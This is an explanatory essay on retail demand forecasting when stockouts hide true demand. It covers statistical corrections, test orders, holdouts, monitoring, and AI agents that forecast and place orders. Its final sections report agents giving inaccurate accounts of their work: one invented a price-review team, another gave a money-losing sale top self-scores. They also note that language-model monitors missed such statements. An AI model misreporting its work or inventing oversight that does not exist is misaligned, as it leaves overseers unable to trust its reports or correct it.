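One possible explanation is that people are better at supplying a missing fact than at calculating an order. A merchant may know that a garage chain is about to open nearby, but not how much safety stock that calls for. If the merchant raises the forecast and the software works out the order, the company can use both the merchant's knowledge and the software's calculation. But the experiments may have differed in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

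Planners can only supply facts missing from the model if they still hear them. Amazon's vendor managers used to talk to the brands. By 2018, a manufacturer proposing a short-term discount entered it into a website, which determined whether Amazon accepted the deal and how many units it would buy. A website can collect information about planned advertising only if somebody thought to include the question, whereas a supplier in conversation might mention a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

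Planners also use the software's past errors to decide when to intervene. For *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People lowered forecasts when earlier ones had been too high and raised them when earlier ones had been too low. They made bigger changes after errors by a system labeled AI than after identical errors by a traditional model, probably because they had expected more of the AI. As the software improved, they changed its forecasts less.

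This is sensible if the recorded errors are accurate. But when stockouts shrink the recorded error, as in the 80-or-120 example, a planner who trusts the record will make smaller and smaller corrections as the forecast gets worse. Conversely, a planner might lose confidence in a system whose correct warnings led the company to prevent the problem.

McKinley and colleagues advise planners to override the forecast only when they know about a special event that is missing from the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier or a storm. This would probably prevent many bad overrides, including the supermarket staff's cuts. It wouldn't help with a forecast that had drifted down because of ordinary stockouts, since no special event would be involved.

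### Practice

Planners who rarely change a forecast may eventually lose the ability to make a good one. There seems to be little direct research on this in demand planning, but psychologists have long worried about it in other fields. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the operators of industrial plants with the hardest cases, which they are less prepared to handle because they no longer do the routine work.

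Suppose a buyer makes 200 ordering decisions a week, and software starts making 95% of them. The remaining 10 are mostly unusual cases, such as a new product or a supplier that has gone out of business. Over a 50-week year, the buyer makes 500 decisions instead of 10,000. If the software then fails, the buyer has to make ordinary decisions again after a year of mostly unusual ones. A new colleague may never have made an ordinary decision.

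Experienced people may also leave. Kwon recalled that vendor managers used to spend much of their time before a big holiday thinking about what to order, and that this was "slowly getting taken away". The Los Angeles Times reported that some former members of Amazon's retail team had gone to work for brands that wanted help selling on Amazon. A company can sometimes rehire the people it has lost. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026) mentions that Ford replaced engineers with AI and later rehired them when the software couldn't match their experience. Rehiring no longer works once the experienced people have retired or their knowledge is out of date.

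But practice alone doesn't make people good forecasters. The supermarket staff placed orders several times a week and still misread stockouts. In laboratory versions of the newsvendor problem, Bolton and colleagues (2012) found that professional managers were as prone to anchoring as students. People also need to find out how their decisions turned out, and a planner who never hears about lost sales can repeat the same mistake for years.

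When a company compares its planners with its software, the planners may be out of practice while engineers have been improving the software every month. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), the organization theorists Barbara Levitt and James March called a similar problem a competency trap. An organization gets better at the procedure it uses most, so it keeps choosing that procedure, even if another would have been better with as much practice. The software may win the comparison because it is better, or because the planners have had only ten decisions a week to learn from.

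### Why the company may not notice

A company can update its model constantly and still miss what is wrong with it. *Algorithmic routines and dynamic inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2022) examines how this happened at the credit rating agency Moody's. Its M3 Prime model, which helped to rate securities backed by home loans, was successful at first. In 2006 Moody's added a version for subprime loans, which are loans to riskier borrowers. By 2008 the agency had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top rating, according to Warwick Business School. In 2017 it agreed to pay $864 million to settle government claims over its ratings.

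Omidvar and colleagues identify four ways in which an organization can take action without really changing. All of them have likely equivalents in retail:

- "Bounded retheorization" means revising a model without questioning the theory behind it. A retailer may retrain its forecast every month and never ask whether sales are a good measure of demand.
- "Sedimentation of assumptions" means that people stop noticing what they have assumed about the model's inputs. Planners may forget that the stock record could be wrong.
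- "Simulation of the unknown future" can give false confidence. A retailer might test its plan for next winter on sales from past winters when it ran out of coats.
- "Specialized compartmentalization" leaves each department with one part of the problem. Planners may see accurate unit forecasts while the finance department sees the markdowns that made them accurate.

This study covers one organization, so it shows how algorithmic inertia can arise but not how common it is. Moody's also faced a dramatic change in the housing market rather than a forecast that shaped its own data. But the habits that stopped Moody's from responding to that change could equally stop a retailer from finding a feedback loop. Monthly retraining may even make this worse by giving managers the impression that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

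Companies can also learn the wrong lesson from real results. Levitt and March used the term superstitious learning for when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood what caused the outcome. One example is the planner who cut the curry order to 12, sold all 12 and threw nothing away. Another is a retailer that automates its buying in a year when demand rises by 10%, then credits the software for the growth. Levitt and March pointed out that almost any routine will seem to succeed in very good times. Amazon was growing quickly while it handed its buying to software, so its growth alone is little evidence of how good the software was.

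A different problem arises when people stop trying something after a bad result, because they never find out whether it usually goes better. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a retailer tries 100 new products, each equally likely to sell 40 or 160 units in any month, so each has average demand of 100. The retailer forecasts from each product's average sales so far and drops any product whose forecast is below 50. After one month, it drops the roughly 50 products that sold 40, and their forecasts stay at 40. It keeps selling nearly all the others, and their forecasts gradually fall from 160 to about 100. The average forecast across all 100 products ends up at about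 70, even though the sales figures were accurate. The retailer corrected the forecasts that were too high because it kept selling those products, but it could correct the low ones only by selling the dropped products again.

The hot stove effect can also make a company too wary of overrides. If a category manager approves one unusual order and it goes badly, the manager may refuse similar requests and never learn that most of them would have worked. Recording each refused request and the planner's reason would take little work and preserve some of the evidence. If a planner asked for 150 units, the company ordered 100 and 30 were left over, the planner was wrong. If all 100 had sold by Wednesday, the company would at least have a reason to order more next time to test whether the extra units sell.

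## Obtaining evidence the forecast did not shape

A company that ordered 100 units and sold them all by Wednesday can't tell from that week alone whether 150 would have sold. It can estimate the missing demand from other weeks, order 150 next time, let some stores follow a different ordering rule, or look for signs of demand outside its sales. It needs independent evidence, meaning data whose values do not depend on the forecast being tested. Few kinds of evidence are completely independent, and those that come closest tend to cost the most.

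### Correcting the sales history

The cheapest remedy is to correct past sales for stockouts. The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958 and widely used in studies of patient survival, does this without assuming any particular pattern of demand. Suppose a shop stocked different amounts on five days. On four days it had leftovers and sold 60, 90, 110 and 120 units. On the fifth it sold out at 80. Each day starts with a fifth of the weight. Demand on the sold-out day was probably above 80, so the method splits that day's weight equally among the three days with higher sales. This gives an estimated average demand of about 97 units, compared with average sales of 92.

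The method assumes that stock levels are independent of demand. If the shop stocked only 80 units because it expected a quiet day, the correction overestimates demand. If it ran short because a festival had emptied its supplier's warehouse, the correction underestimates demand. A company that orders by forecast always has some link between stock and demand. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) tests ordering rules on simulations built from retail records, about a third of which were censored. The simulations include cases where stock is lowest when demand is highest and cases where the two rise together.

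Tobit models instead assume a shape for demand, usually a bell curve, and use it to estimate the demand that stockouts hide. If demand at the station shop follows a bell curve with an average of 100 sandwiches and a standard deviation of 20, then on days when all 117 sandwiches sell, customers wanted about 128 on average. Pedregal and Trapero built this correction into exponential smoothing. Their model requires each day's stock level, and one version also uses hourly sales, so that if a product runs out at 3 p.m., the morning's sales still count in full. In their simulations, the corrected forecasts were equally accurate whatever stockout rate the company aimed for. The test was made easier because at least some of the simulated demand came from the same kind of model that the correction assumes.

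### Demand above the highest stock

Suppose the company in the 80-or-120 example has never stocked more than 100 units. On half of all days it sells 80 and has leftovers, and on the other half it sells out. Its sales would be the same whether customers wanted 101 units on the busy days or 500. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates demand on sold-out days from days when higher demand was fully observed, and this company has no such days. A Tobit model would give an estimate, but it would depend mostly on the shape the model assumes for the distribution of demand.

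Regret is the extra cost a company pays compared with one that knows the true pattern of demand. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) prove in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* that regret can shrink toward zero as data accumulate only if the highest past stock was at least as large as the best order. If a lost sale costs $4 and a leftover unit costs $1, the best order covers demand on 80% of days. If the highest past stock was 100 and that covers demand on only 50% of days, the best order is above 100, and no amount of past sales data will show how far above.

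The company can still limit its losses if it is willing to assume a maximum. Let λ be the highest past stock, W the share of days on which it covered demand, q the share the company wants to cover, and M the most that customers could ever want. The order with the smallest worst-case regret is

λ + (M − λ) × (q − W) / (1 − W).

If the company is sure that demand never exceeds 150, this gives an order of 100 + 50 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 130. That order costs at most $30 a day more than the best one, which happens if busy-day demand is either barely above 100 or exactly 150. With the actual busy-day demand of 120, the extra cost is $10 a day. The $30 maximum stays the same however many years of sales capped at 100 the company records.

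This condition is fairly easy to check. Hssaine and Sinclair's method uses only the days with the highest stock and tests whether the share of those days that ended with leftovers is clearly above or below the target. If the share is clearly above, the company orders the usual percentile. If it is clearly below, the company orders the cautious amount described above, and if the difference is too small to tell, it orders the highest past stock. Many companies could make the same comparison in a spreadsheet, provided their stock records are right.

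In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) calculate the exact worst-case regret of several ordering rules. When all past sales have the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier rule stops improving after a few dozen observations. A rule that treats sales as demand can get worse with more data, because the capped figures outweigh the few accurate ones. A company using that rule may therefore do worse with ten years of capped sales than with one month of accurate figures.

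### Buying extra stock to learn

A company can see demand above 100 by stocking more than 100. Kumar and Mouchtaki find that doing this even a few times helps a lot. With 50 past observations, replacing one capped observation with one that showed all demand cut the Kaplan–Meier rule's worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. In another comparison, a company stocked 70% of the highest possible demand on 95 days and the full amount on five. Its guarantee was about as good as if it had stocked 90% on all 100 days, almost 30% more than its usual level.

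These are worst-case figures, and a real product may gain more or less. In the 80-or-120 example, suppose the company's forecast and order have both settled at 80, and it tests an order of 120 a day for a week. Ordering 80 loses an average of 20 sales a day, while ordering 120 leaves an average of 20 units unsold. If a lost sale costs $4 and an unsold unit costs $1, the daily cost falls from $80 to $20, so the test saves $60 a day and also shows that average demand is 100.

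If the costs are reversed, the test costs an extra $60 a day, or an average of $6 a day if the company runs it one week in ten. But with those costs the company should order enough to cover demand on only 20% of days, and 80 is already the best order, so learning the true demand wouldn't change it. The test would be worth running only if the company wanted the information for something else, such as deciding how large a store to rent.

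The company could also start with a smaller test by ordering 81 units when the forecast is 80. This leaves at most one unit unsold a day, and if all 81 sell on some days, the forecast was too low on those days. To find out by how much, the company can raise the order in steps until average sales stop rising. It should keep the price and display the same and store the extra units in the back room, so that it doesn't measure the effect of a discount or a fuller shelf instead.

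### How often to test

Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009) and Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013) studied how much a company must lose while it learns. Both assumed that the pattern of demand is unknown but doesn't change. According to Lugosi and colleagues, Huh and Rusmevichientong's method adjusts the order after each period, and its total regret over T periods grows no faster than √T. Between period 100 and period 10,000, the limit on the total rises tenfold, so the limit on the average per period falls to a tenth. If demand can take any value in a range and no part of the range is too unlikely, total regret grows like log T, which doubles between those two periods.

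For products sold in whole units, the method requires a record of whether the company turned anybody away. A shop that sells exactly 80 sandwiches can't tell from the till whether an 81st customer came. Besbes and Muharremoglu showed that with sales figures alone, regret keeps growing like log T, because the company can never entirely stop testing. If the company sees all demand, or only whether it lost a sale, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it trades. Noting whether anyone asked for a sandwich after they ran out can therefore give the shop much of the benefit of counting every lost customer.

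Demand changes, so a test run in a quiet week can mislead the company until the next test. Lugosi and colleagues' method doesn't assume stable demand, and its regret over T periods still grows roughly like √T, with or without censoring. But that regret is measured against the best single order quantity, which is a low standard for a product that sells mostly in December.

In *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control*, Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to decide when to order more. In each period, the model fills in the hidden demand with random values that fit the record, so a day that sold out at 80 gets a number above 80. The system then places the order that would have been best for the completed history. When the record contains little about high demand, the filled-in values vary a lot, and some of the resulting orders are large enough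 to reveal more about it.

Regret again grows roughly like √T, plus a penalty for filling in demand badly. The company can't observe that penalty directly. Mukherjee and colleagues can tie it to the model's fit with recorded sales only if the system always has at least some minimum chance of ordering the maximum. Their upper bound on the model's hidden error is ten times as high if that chance is 1% than if it is 10%. In their experiments, the system began with three periods of exploratory orders and then followed its own estimates, which doesn't guarantee the minimum chance. It still matched a standard method that had been given the right family of demand curves. On real sales data, its clearest gains came when stockouts were most frequent.

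### Randomized holdouts

A company with many stores can have some of them follow a different rule while the rest continue as usual. If it picks those stores at random, the two groups should differ only by the rule and by chance.

A lottery can also measure the feedback. Shops A and B, which give more shelf space to products with higher forecasts, both settled at a forecast of 100 with no recorded error, so Hardt's calculation of their feedback strength, which works only while forecasts are changing, no longer applies. If each were a chain, it could raise the forecast to 110 in half its stores, chosen at random, and let staff respond as usual. Average sales would rise by 4 units in chain A's test stores and by 9 in chain B's. If a store's weekly sales had a standard deviation of 20, each chain would need about 128 stores in each group to reduce the typical error in comparing the two groups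 to 2.5 units, which is enough to distinguish 4 from 9, though not with great confidence.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, develop a test of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes. They assign predictions at random and check whether the outcomes differ between the groups. Simply comparing products with high and low forecasts isn't enough, because a good forecast would also be higher for products that were going to sell anyway. If the outcome happens with probability a under one prediction and b under the other, the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

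N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

Suppose a slow-selling drill has a 50% chance of selling at least once in a week if its forecast is low, and 60% if its forecast is high and staff display it better as a result. The formula gives about 190 store-weeks per group. If the chances are 50% and 51%, it gives about 19,200. These are minimums, since a test of exactly that size would miss the effect about half the time. Finding it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many store-weeks. A retailer that finds no feedback in a small test has learned only that the feedback isn't large. Weak feedback on each of 50,000 products could still add up to a lot of money.

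Field experiments in retail are harder to control. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day experiment at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that began on September 1, 2025. A new model placed the replenishment orders for some combinations of product and warehouse, and JD.com's existing algorithm placed the rest. For the control group, the researchers picked the products from the same category that were closest in demand and turnover. This is weaker than random assignment, because matched products may differ in ways nobody measured. By October the model managed 331 products, with what the researchers describe as significant cost savings. But they concluded that they couldn't accurately evaluate stockouts and the resulting losses, because the recorded sales resulted from the model's orders.

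A holdout therefore needs a measure of success that stockouts don't distort. Profit is better than forecast accuracy, though it still leaves out customers who went elsewhere for good.

### When test and control affect each other

Comparing two groups works only if the rule used for one doesn't change results in the other. Suppose a truck holds 200 cases, and customers want 120 cases of each of two juice brands. Under the old rule, the company ships 100 of each. It then tests a new rule on the first brand and orders 120 cases, which leaves room for only 80 of the second. The first brand outsells the second by 50%. If the company applied the new rule to both brands, it would order 120 cases of each, receive 100 of each and sell the same amount as before.

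Switching every product back and forth between rules avoids that problem but creates another when unsold stock carries over to the next week. Suppose customers want 100 jars of honey a week. The old rule orders 90 jars without checking for leftovers, because there are never any when it is used alone. The new rule orders enough to bring stock up to 110. The company would sell 90 jars a week if it always used the old rule and 100 if it always used the new one. If it alternates weekly, each new-rule week leaves 10 jars for the old-rule week that follows, so the company sells 100 jars in both and the new rule appears not to increase sales.

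*Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows that this bias occurs more generally. When both forecasts are too low and the new one is less so, switching back and forth between them understates the improvement. When the new forecast has the same average but is less erratic, it leaves less stock behind than the old one, and switching overstates the improvement. The first result is a problem for a company that suspects stockouts have lowered its forecasts, because it will be testing that kind of change. This bias doesn't affect sandwiches, because the shop throws out its leftovers every night. For honey, the company could run each rule for several weeks at a time and ignore the first week or two.

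*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) offers a check that a company can use without knowing how the groups affect each other. Companies often extend a change in stages, perhaps to 5% of stores, then 20%, then 50%. If the measured gain per store changes as the share grows, the stores are probably affecting each other, as they would if new displays drew customers from neighboring branches. A retailer has to be careful with timing, since a gain measured in November may shrink by January for reasons unrelated to the other stores.

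### Shadow and archived forecasts

Many companies first run a new model as a shadow model, comparing its forecasts with sales but not acting on them. This costs little and adds no risk of empty shelves, but what the shop has to sell still depends on the live model's forecasts.

In the 80-or-120 example, suppose the live model forecasts 80 and the company orders 80. A shadow model correctly forecasts 100.

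| | Average sales | Live model's bias | Shadow model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, order of 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 too high |
| Test weeks, order of 120 | 100 | 20 too low | 0 |

Sales data from a year of ordinary weeks would favor keeping the worse model. If the company also retrains the shadow model on those sales, the shadow model's forecast will fall to 80 as well, and the agreement between the two models may look like confirmation.

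In a simulation, each forecasting method can have its own sales history. Pedregal and Trapero did this because each of their methods had set its own stock levels. A real shop has only one history, which it can partly replay for a rule that orders less than the live model did. If the shop stocked 120 units and sold 95, it would have sold 90 had it stocked only 90. But if it stocked 80 and sold them all, it can't work out how many it would have sold with 100.

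A company should save each forecast before anyone adjusts it, along with the price and stock it assumed. Otherwise, someone might later score an adjusted order of 117 as though it were the original forecast of 100. Saving the forecast keeps it intact, but the forecast may still have influenced the sales figure it is compared with.

Simple benchmarks, such as forecasting that next week will be the same as last week, can reveal that an expensive model adds nothing, but they don't protect against hidden demand. Average sales were 80 both last week and this week, so this benchmark also has no error. A better benchmark would start from sales in an older period when the shop had plenty of stock and adjust for the change in visitor numbers.

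A shadow model is probably most useful for deciding where to experiment. If its forecasts differ from the live model's by more than 20% for 300 of a chain's 10,000 products, the chain can order extra stock of those 300 in a few stores and order the rest as usual.

### Shelves, requests and customers

An auditor who finds an empty shelf in a store has learned something that the sales history may not contain. Sometimes the product is in the building but customers can't find it. Oliva, Chuang and Liu worked with a manufacturer and a retail service company on a field experiment in a national retailer's stores. They asked whether outside auditors could reduce such cases, whether the audits would be economical, and whether sales would rise as a result. The main objection to audits is cost, since each visit covers one store on one day.

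A company can spend less by sending people to check shelves only where sales look suspiciously low. Suppose a product's shelf is empty 5% of the time, and customers who find the product buy an average of two a day, independently of each other. With the product on the shelf, three days without a sale would happen only about once in 400 times, so after three such days there is about a 95% chance that the shelf is empty. For a product that sells twice a month, a week without a sale raises that chance only from 5% to about 8%, so most visits would find the product on the shelf.

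Sensors can replace some of these visits. Zeng, Agarwal and Stamatopoulos paired sales data from about 5,000 stores of a large American chain with the real-time locations of about 15,000 promotional displays. Without such location data, brands have to send somebody to check whether a display left the stockroom. If nobody checks, an analyst may blame the forecast for poor sales when the store never put the product out.

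Companies that record customers' requests before filling them can also use those records to study prices. If 640 people preorder a coat at $55, and each dollar off the price adds about 12 buyers, the company can estimate that 700 would have ordered at $50. *Online Pricing and Allocation with Demand Learning and Fulfillment Cost* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses past requests in this way to evaluate prices the seller didn't charge. The method doesn't work for an ordinary shop that sees only its sales.

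A shop with a loyalty program can estimate some of the sales it lost to empty shelves. If one in five members who visit in the afternoon normally buys a ready-made curry, and 100 members come in after the curry sells out at noon, the shop probably lost about 20 sales to members alone. The same records could show the coat chain how many of its January bargain hunters had paid full price the year before. But members may not be typical customers, and those who have given up on a badly stocked shop stop appearing in its records.

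The coat chain's margins and markdowns showed that its forecast was too high, but these measures are much less useful for detecting a forecast that is too low, because a shop that sells out every day has low waste and good margins.

### Monitoring a model that people act on

Researchers have studied the same problem more closely in hospitals. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. If doctors trust the model, they arrange early follow-up appointments for patients it rates as high-risk. Some of those patients then stay well, so its predictions for them look wrong.

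Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 60 of them would return if none had a follow-up appointment. Doctors give appointments to 90 of the 100, chosen at random, and each appointment halves the patient's risk to 30%. Then 27 of those 90 patients return, along with 6 of the other 10. The recorded return rate is 33%, although the model correctly identified a group with a 60% risk without follow-up.

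If the choice was random, the hospital can estimate the right answer by counting each of the 10 untreated patients as ten people, since each had a one-in-ten chance of being left out. This gives six times ten, or 60. But the estimate is based on only 10 patients, so it could easily have been 40 or 80 by chance.

Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring procedures in simulations where patients' risk suddenly changed. Each procedure checked average accuracy, accuracy within groups of patients, or whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group, using data from either doctors' ordinary decisions or partly randomized treatment. A simple check that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm fastest when the change affected all patients, but partly because treatment had already made the model look worse. In some other cases it was among the slowest.

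The check for overly extreme predictions was the most reliable. Randomization gave more patients a follow-up than doctors had ordered. This sped up detection when the change affected patients who got a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients who didn't, because there were fewer of them. Feng and colleagues thought that ordinary data with the third criterion would be a reasonable choice for this hospital. That requires the records to include everything that influences both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes, which nobody can verify from the records.

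Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that these procedures raise an alarm without measuring how accurate the model is. They also think that once doctors rely on predictions, withholding them from randomly chosen patients becomes hard to justify. They propose estimating the effect of the treatment separately and adding back the cases it prevented. In the example, 90 appointments each reduced the risk by 30 percentage points, which prevented 27 returns. Adding these to the 33 that occurred gives 60. In their simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated made the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it was, and the correction removed nearly all of that error.

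This correction needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that appointments cut the risk by 40 points instead of 30, it would calculate that 69 of the 100 patients would have returned without them, and would think the model better than it is. Retraining without any correction can cause the opposite error. Fybish and Susnjak note that a model retrained on successfully treated patients can underestimate the risk for similar patients who don't get the treatment.

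A retailer can use the same arithmetic for promotions. The shop that forecasts 400 sales, runs a promotion and sells 600 can subtract the 200 extra sales and find that its forecast was right. To learn that the promotion adds 200, it has to skip the promotion in some randomly chosen weeks when it forecasts low sales. If it skips one in ten, it gives up an average of 20 sales per low-forecast week.

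## AI agents that forecast and place the orders

A retailer that skips promotions in some weeks to test its forecast needs someone to choose the weeks and interpret the results. A language-model agent could do this, as well as the forecasting and ordering. Such an agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to repeatedly read information, choose an action and carry it out with tools such as email or a supplier's website.

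At the station shop, software forecast 100 sandwiches, a rule turned that into an order of 117, and a person could look at both numbers before the order went out. An AI agent can read the till records, choose a quantity and send the order in one step. It may not record a forecast at all, in which case nobody can score the forecast separately from the order.

Agents can also repeat the cycle much faster. In the 80-or-120 example, the company updated its forecast monthly, and the forecast took five months to fall from 100 to within one unit of 80. If an agent updates it every night and predicts that tomorrow's sales will match today's, the forecast falls to 80 after the first low-demand day and stays there. On average, this happens within two days. A careful agent would average sales over a longer period, but a person reviewing the orders once a month would still see only the end of the process.

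The agent also writes the explanation that a reviewer reads. If it orders 80 sandwiches and the shop sells them all, it can report that demand was 80 and that nothing was wasted. The till records are consistent with both statements, although the first is wrong. But an agent can also read things that ordinary forecasting software can't, such as an email from a customer asking why the sandwiches are always gone by noon.

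### Four agents in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in the beer game, a classroom supply chain simulation, with AI agents. Each agent ran one company and decided how much to order each week for 25 weeks. Leftover stock and unfilled orders both cost money. The researchers ran each setup 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which students and experienced managers got similar results.

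Older models' costs were roughly double the students', and two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time. Newer models beat the students without any special preparation. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. With better instructions, shared data and a spending limit, the saving reached 80%.

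| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. Qwen-3 4B's worst run therefore cost less than half the student average, while the worst runs of the other two untrained models cost more than that average. A company that tried GPT-5 mini only once could easily overestimate or underestimate it.

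These differences arose even though every run had the same customers, instructions and rules. Long and colleagues call the pattern "agent bullwhip", because orders differed more between runs the further up the chain an agent was, and more as the weeks went by. They split the variance of an order q into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)].

The first part comes from changes in customer demand D. The second comes from the agents, which respond differently each time even when demand is the same. To isolate the second part, the researchers fixed customer demand at four cases every week. This reduced the first part to zero, but the orders still varied widely up the chain.

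Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help, even with 100 answers per order. If the model is almost equally likely to order 8 cases or 20, the most common answer can change from one run to the next. Long and colleagues also found that the models made systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, and taking the most common answer doesn't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

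### What made the agents more reliable

A spending limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick by stopping agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of beer. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. In the experiment with the larger saving, the limit was twice total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance. A real company would have to base the limit on its own forecast. If true demand were more than twice that forecast, the limit would hold down sales and help hide the error.

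Telling every agent what customers had bought that week lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. When the researchers added five weeks of history and an analysis of it, GPT-4o mini improved further, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone.

Extra training helped most. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play simulated games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. One shared model learned from all four positions. When they instead trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, the agents did worse than with no extra training. Long and colleagues attribute the success to system-wide feedback. But their best version also scored each decision by the later costs of the position that made it, so the benefit may have come mainly from training one model on all four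 jobs.

The beer game leaves out hidden demand, because unfilled orders stay on the books until they are filled, so each agent eventually learns everything its customer asked for. An agent that plays the game well could still mistake sales for demand in a shop where customers leave when an item is out of stock.

### Human biases in the agents' orders

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) made the game easier in one respect. Weekly demand was always equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so a busy week gave the agents no reason to expect more busy weeks. The variance of orders still increased by 74% to 82% along the chain, depending on the models. In the same game, a simple non-AI formula that set a stock target from recent demand showed no statistically significant amplification.

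Agents from both model families in the study, DeepSeek and GPT, gave too little weight to beer they had already ordered. Sterman found the same mistake in people.

Better models didn't always help. Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent in a chain with a stronger model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1. When that agent ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell but the chain's total costs rose, partly because each agent was set up to minimize its own costs. The problem disappeared when all the agents could see each other's stock and unfilled orders. Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that stock information often made the swings worse. The two experiments used different models and goals, so a company would need to test what information helps its own agents.

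On average, the agents' orders varied far less than people's, largely because a few people placed enormous orders. In one of the human studies that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, the variance of orders averaged 8,434, but the median variance was only 20. The agents' median variances, without shared information, ranged from 12 to 23.

Agents may also make different forecasting errors from people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave 11 language models the same tasks as the human participants in nine published operations experiments. In one experiment, participants forecast demand from past figures. When underlying demand was stable, they should have ignored their latest forecast error. People adjusted their forecasts by 59% of the error, compared with 15% to 40% for the four models whose figures the paper discusses. When demand was shifting,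 the right adjustment was 94%. People adjusted by 89%, but the four models adjusted by only 26% to 71%.

If demand for a product permanently doubled from 100 to 200, the next forecast would be 189 at the human rate and 126 at the lowest of the models' rates. A shop that ordered 126 would sell out and record 126 sales, so the forecast would look right.

In other experiments the models often erred in the same direction as people. Nine of the 11 ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. In the beer game, sharing stock information steadies people's orders, but it steadied the orders of only two models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out models built for step-by-step reasoning, and all 11 are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current agents.

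### Agents that run shops

Agents have also run small real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the AI company's offices run by Claudius, a version of its model Claude. The shop lost money at first, but weeks with a loss became rare in a second phase with newer models and better tools. It helped that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and that its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything.

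People still stocked the shelves and approved purchases, and they caught errors that the agents missed. Claudius and a second agent, acting as its chief executive, were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large onion delivery months ahead. An employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic's partner in the project, the startup Andon Labs, had agents running seven vending machines in various offices by August 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another customer had asked it to include trust and business scores in every message, and the agent gave this sale 10 out of 10 on both, so anyone who tracked the business by those scores would have thought it was doing very well.

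When someone asked another agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing team that reviewed every change, then gave four names, but no such team existed. Andon Labs used other language models to monitor its agents, but these monitors received only short stretches of messages and often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. A reviewer relying only on the agent's account would have believed that at least two people had checked each price.

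Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. People do the physical work, but one of the company's founders describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). The San Francisco agent, Luna, ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The café's agent, Mona, also overbought, ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers.

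The shelf is a good record of what Mona shouldn't have bought, but it can't display what customers wanted and Mona never ordered.

An agent can also forget its own past decisions. Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A similar lapse could distort a forecast. An agent that forgot about a supplier's shortage in March might later mistake March's low sales for low demand.

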